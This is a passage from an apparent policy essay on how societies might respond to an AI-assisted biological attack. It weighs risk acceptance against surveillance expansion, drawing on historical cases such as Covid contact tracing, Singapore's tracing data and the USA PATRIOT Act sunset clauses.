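Defences are still worth building in that case, and they would reduce how much monitoring a society needed. But accepting the risk would be reasonable only if there were good evidence that the starting risk was very low. The small number of past biological attacks is some evidence of this, though AI could make that evidence out of date.

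### Whether acceptance would survive a disaster

Even a small risk will probably lead to an attack eventually. If one succeeds every hundred years on average, there is a 22 per cent chance of at least one in the first 25 years. A society that accepts the risk therefore needs to know what it will do after an attack.

Bostrom expects that the ruin of a few cities would create strong support for universal monitoring. Kapoor and Narayanan give an early example, in which bombings after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that attacks and government repression can feed each other. Governments might also ban research they need for defence. If they stopped most work on synthetic biology after an attack, for instance, scientists could be less able to deal with the next pandemic.

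The reaction is not always so strong or lasting. The United States did not restore its controls on encryption after September 11. During the Covid pandemic, South Korea traced infected people through phone locations and card payments, and many countries introduced contact-tracing apps, most of which they later shut down. But even temporary systems could be put to other uses. Singapore's government had said it would use data from its app only to trace infections, then acknowledged in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament later limited this to serious crimes.

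Surveillance introduced after an AI-assisted attack would probably be harder to end than surveillance introduced during a pandemic, because the threat of another attack may not recede. Its scope would largely depend on how the attacker had worked. If investigators found months of incriminating conversations on a company's servers, people would demand stricter monitoring by AI companies. If the attacker had used a private copy of a model, people would demand stricter monitoring of personal computers too.

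Kapoor and Narayanan argue that policymakers must invest heavily in defences now or be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. They are not confident that the US government will do so, because building defences requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. After an attack, a government that already had DNA screening, stocks of respirators and a way to repair software quickly could strengthen them, while a government without these defences would have few ways to reassure a frightened public other than surveillance.

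Legislators could also decide in advance how long emergency powers may last. Congress tried this in the USA PATRIOT Act, which set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006, and the last few lapsed only in 2020.
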